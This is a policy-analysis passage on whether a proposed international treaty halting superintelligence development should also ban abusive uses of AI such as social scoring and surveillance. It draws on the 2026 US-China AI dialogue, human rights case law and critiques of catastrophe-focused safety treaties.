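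A use ban can work without full membership. If 60 countries banned social scoring and China stayed out, people in those 60 countries would still be protected. That favours separating the safety treaty, which almost every country must join, from a use-ban treaty that can begin with whichever governments are willing.

This solution would mostly attract governments whose citizens need the ban least. A government that scores its citizens has little reason to join a treaty that only forbids scoring. It might accept the ban in exchange for limits on foreign AI that it fears. If a separate treaty sets those limits first, other countries have nothing left to trade for the ban. But they could raise the ban while negotiating the limits, without insisting on it, to see how that government responds.

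It is hard to say how likely a refusal is. Negotiators in Strasbourg dropped their list of bans, but China took no part, and the reasons remain disputed. Evidence from the UN is also inconclusive. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, more than 1,500 written submissions preceded the UN's 2026 dialogue on AI governance. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help for countries that lack computers and expertise) first, while most other groups ranked safety first. This suggests that use bans are the top priority of few governments, but the same is true of limits on frontier training.

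Lack of time might be another unstated reason. Scher worried in his talk that a treaty would come too late. Governments could hide computers before inspectors arrived, and AI systems might take over so much of the research that tracking human researchers would no longer help. The Strasbourg talks took 21 months from the first draft to the final one, so adding use bans to a negotiation about superintelligence could cause a dangerous delay. That would justify signing the halt first, but it would not explain why a draft leaves out rights entirely, since one sentence could commit the parties to negotiate a second agreement.

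### Human rights in the US-China dialogue

The two governments that a halt would depend on have begun to talk about AI, after their presidents agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to do so. The official accounts give some idea of what they are prepared to discuss. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said afterwards that the two countries should improve AI governance for the "common welfare of the international community", according to the Chinese government's website, gov.cn. He did not mention rights in the remarks published there.

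Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), citing a commerce ministry briefing, reports that the first session took place in September as part of a round of trade talks. Trade officials have no particular reason to raise the treatment of political prisoners or protesters, so rights may have stayed off the agenda without anyone deciding to exclude them.

Later that month Xi Jinping visited Washington. On 26 September, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). El Imparcial published a Spanish version, *China y Estados Unidos Alcanzan Ocho Resultados y Entendimientos* (2026). The seventh outcome establishes a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. None of the eight mentions human rights, and neither does the English summary in Xinhua's *China,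 U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026). The eighth outcome is the loan of two giant pandas to Zoo Atlanta, so the list was not limited to the most important matters of state.

The White House issued its own fact sheet. The passages that appear in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) describe the dialogue in almost the same words, but use "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI in general, instead of "AI". They don't mention human rights either.

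By November the agenda was more specific. US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When the presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, according to Bessent in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). He added that AI should not be allowed to carry out major military actions autonomously.

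This last agreement limits a particular use of AI, and it could save lives. This report doesn't count it as a use ban because both governments presented it as a matter of security and control. But it weakens the claim that Washington and Beijing will never accept a rule about how they use AI, since they accepted this one, at least verbally. Unlike social scoring, though, it concerns a subject on which each has reason to fear the other.

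These accounts don't show that either government has refused a use ban. They record what the two sides agreed, so they would read the same whether China had rejected a proposal on surveillance or nobody had made one. They also give little reason to expect the two governments to accept the halt itself. Trump said after the September summit that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Drafters who left out everything these two governments currently reject would have to leave out the compute cap too.

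### Does existing human rights law already cover these uses?

Drafters might also leave out use bans because they believe existing law makes them unnecessary. This reason, also inferred, is fairly good for part of the world. General rights can stop particular uses of AI even if no treaty names those uses. In 2020 a court in The Hague struck down SyRI, a Dutch government system that combined personal data to predict welfare fraud, because the law behind it violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated the same right when the Moscow police used face recognition to find and arrest a man who had protested alone and peacefully on the metro.

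The Russian case also shows the limits of the argument. Russia had already left the Council of Europe when the court ruled, and the court had no practical way to make it comply. In the United States and China, the existing law is much harder to use. Only the United States has ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, and it declared that the covenant's main articles were not "self-executing". Americans therefore generally can't rely on them in court unless Congress has passed a law to give them effect. Neither country allows individuals to complain to the UN Human Rights Committee. People in both countries have to depend on national law, which a government can change more easily than a treaty.

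General rights also leave room for dispute. The covenant forbids "arbitrary or unlawful interference" with privacy, but a government that scores its citizens can claim that its system is neither. A specific ban would settle that dispute in advance. States accepted this reasoning for torture, which the covenant prohibited in 1966. In 1984 they adopted a separate convention against it, with a precise definition and a duty to prosecute.

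A badly written ban could, however, make matters worse. If a treaty forbade social scoring only by public authorities, a government might claim that scoring by a state-owned company was acceptable. A one-sentence savings clause would deal with this if it stated that nothing in the treaty permits what other human rights law forbids. Drafters who leave out use bans because they think existing law is sufficient would have good reason to add this clause.

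### The case against narrow treaties

Critics objected to the focus on catastrophe as soon as it reached governments. In March 2023, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the largest models. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other researchers on the social effects of AI replied that the letter focused on hypothetical risks and neglected people whom companies were already harming. That October, more than 100 organizations and individuals, including Amnesty International, complained to Britain's prime minister that his AI Safety Summit shut out the communities most affected by AI. They called for attention to present harms such as biased policing and unfair dismissal by algorithm.

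These objections were about a letter and a conference, but they can also apply to treaties. Diplomats have limited time, and governments that have just completed a difficult agreement on superintelligence may feel they have dealt with AI. A surveillance treaty might then wait for years. Global Partners Digital, which wants enforceable red lines on social scoring and biometric surveillance, would have reason to worry about an agreement that used up the political will for red lines without covering either practice.

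The evidence on whether talk of extinction crowds out other concerns is mixed. In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, who read headlines about catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits of AI. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which already concerned them more. These results are reassuring about public opinion but are weak evidence about negotiations, where one subject can displace another on an agenda even if everyone present cares about both.

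A second argument concerns what counts as safe. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* points out that an AI system's reliability is related to its safety but isn't the same thing. A scoring system can do exactly what its designers intended and still ruin the lives of the people it scores. If a treaty's agency judges AI dangerous only when it could cause a catastrophe, governments can present all other AI as internationally approved. MIRI's description of image recognition as "obviously-safe" shows how easily that could happen.

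The most practical argument for including use bans concerns the power that a strict treaty leaves with governments. Such a treaty gives them new information about computers and researchers. It keeps the most capable future models away from everyone, but governments would still have today's models and the police, soldiers and courts to act on the results. Citizens asked to accept the treaty might reasonably ask in return for a ban on using AI to score or track them, and the campaign for the treaty could gain supporters by offering one.

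Several passages in the treaty proposals partly answer these critics, though none does so point by point. Scholefield and colleagues say only that the risks they exclude are important. Scher and colleagues argue that a halt would give world leaders the years they need to deal with power concentration, misuse and unemployment, and think leaders may not have those years otherwise. If they are right about how close superintelligence is, a rights campaigner should support the halt even without a use ban. But they give no reason to think that governments would use those years to limit surveillance, and some governments might use the time to expand it.

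Scher's talk deals more directly with two rights, as obstacles to the treaty. He acknowledged that a ban on AI research could conflict with the US First Amendment, which protects free speech, and called the legal position ambiguous. He also raised the question of whether AI researchers would lose their freedom of movement. He answered that governments already try to stop intelligence officers and soldiers from defecting, and could apply similar methods to people with critical knowledge of AI. The comparison is flawed because soldiers and intelligence officers accept restrictions when they join, whereas a graduate student in machine learning has not agreed to any.

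One compromise would be to open a halt agreement and an optional protocol with use bans for signature on the same day. A government could join the halt without the protocol, so the use bans would not keep China or the United States out of the halt. The protocol would also give campaigners a finished text to press their governments to sign, and any country that refused would have to do so in public. Its main disadvantage, as with every optional human rights agreement, is that the governments most likely to break the rules would be the least likely to join.
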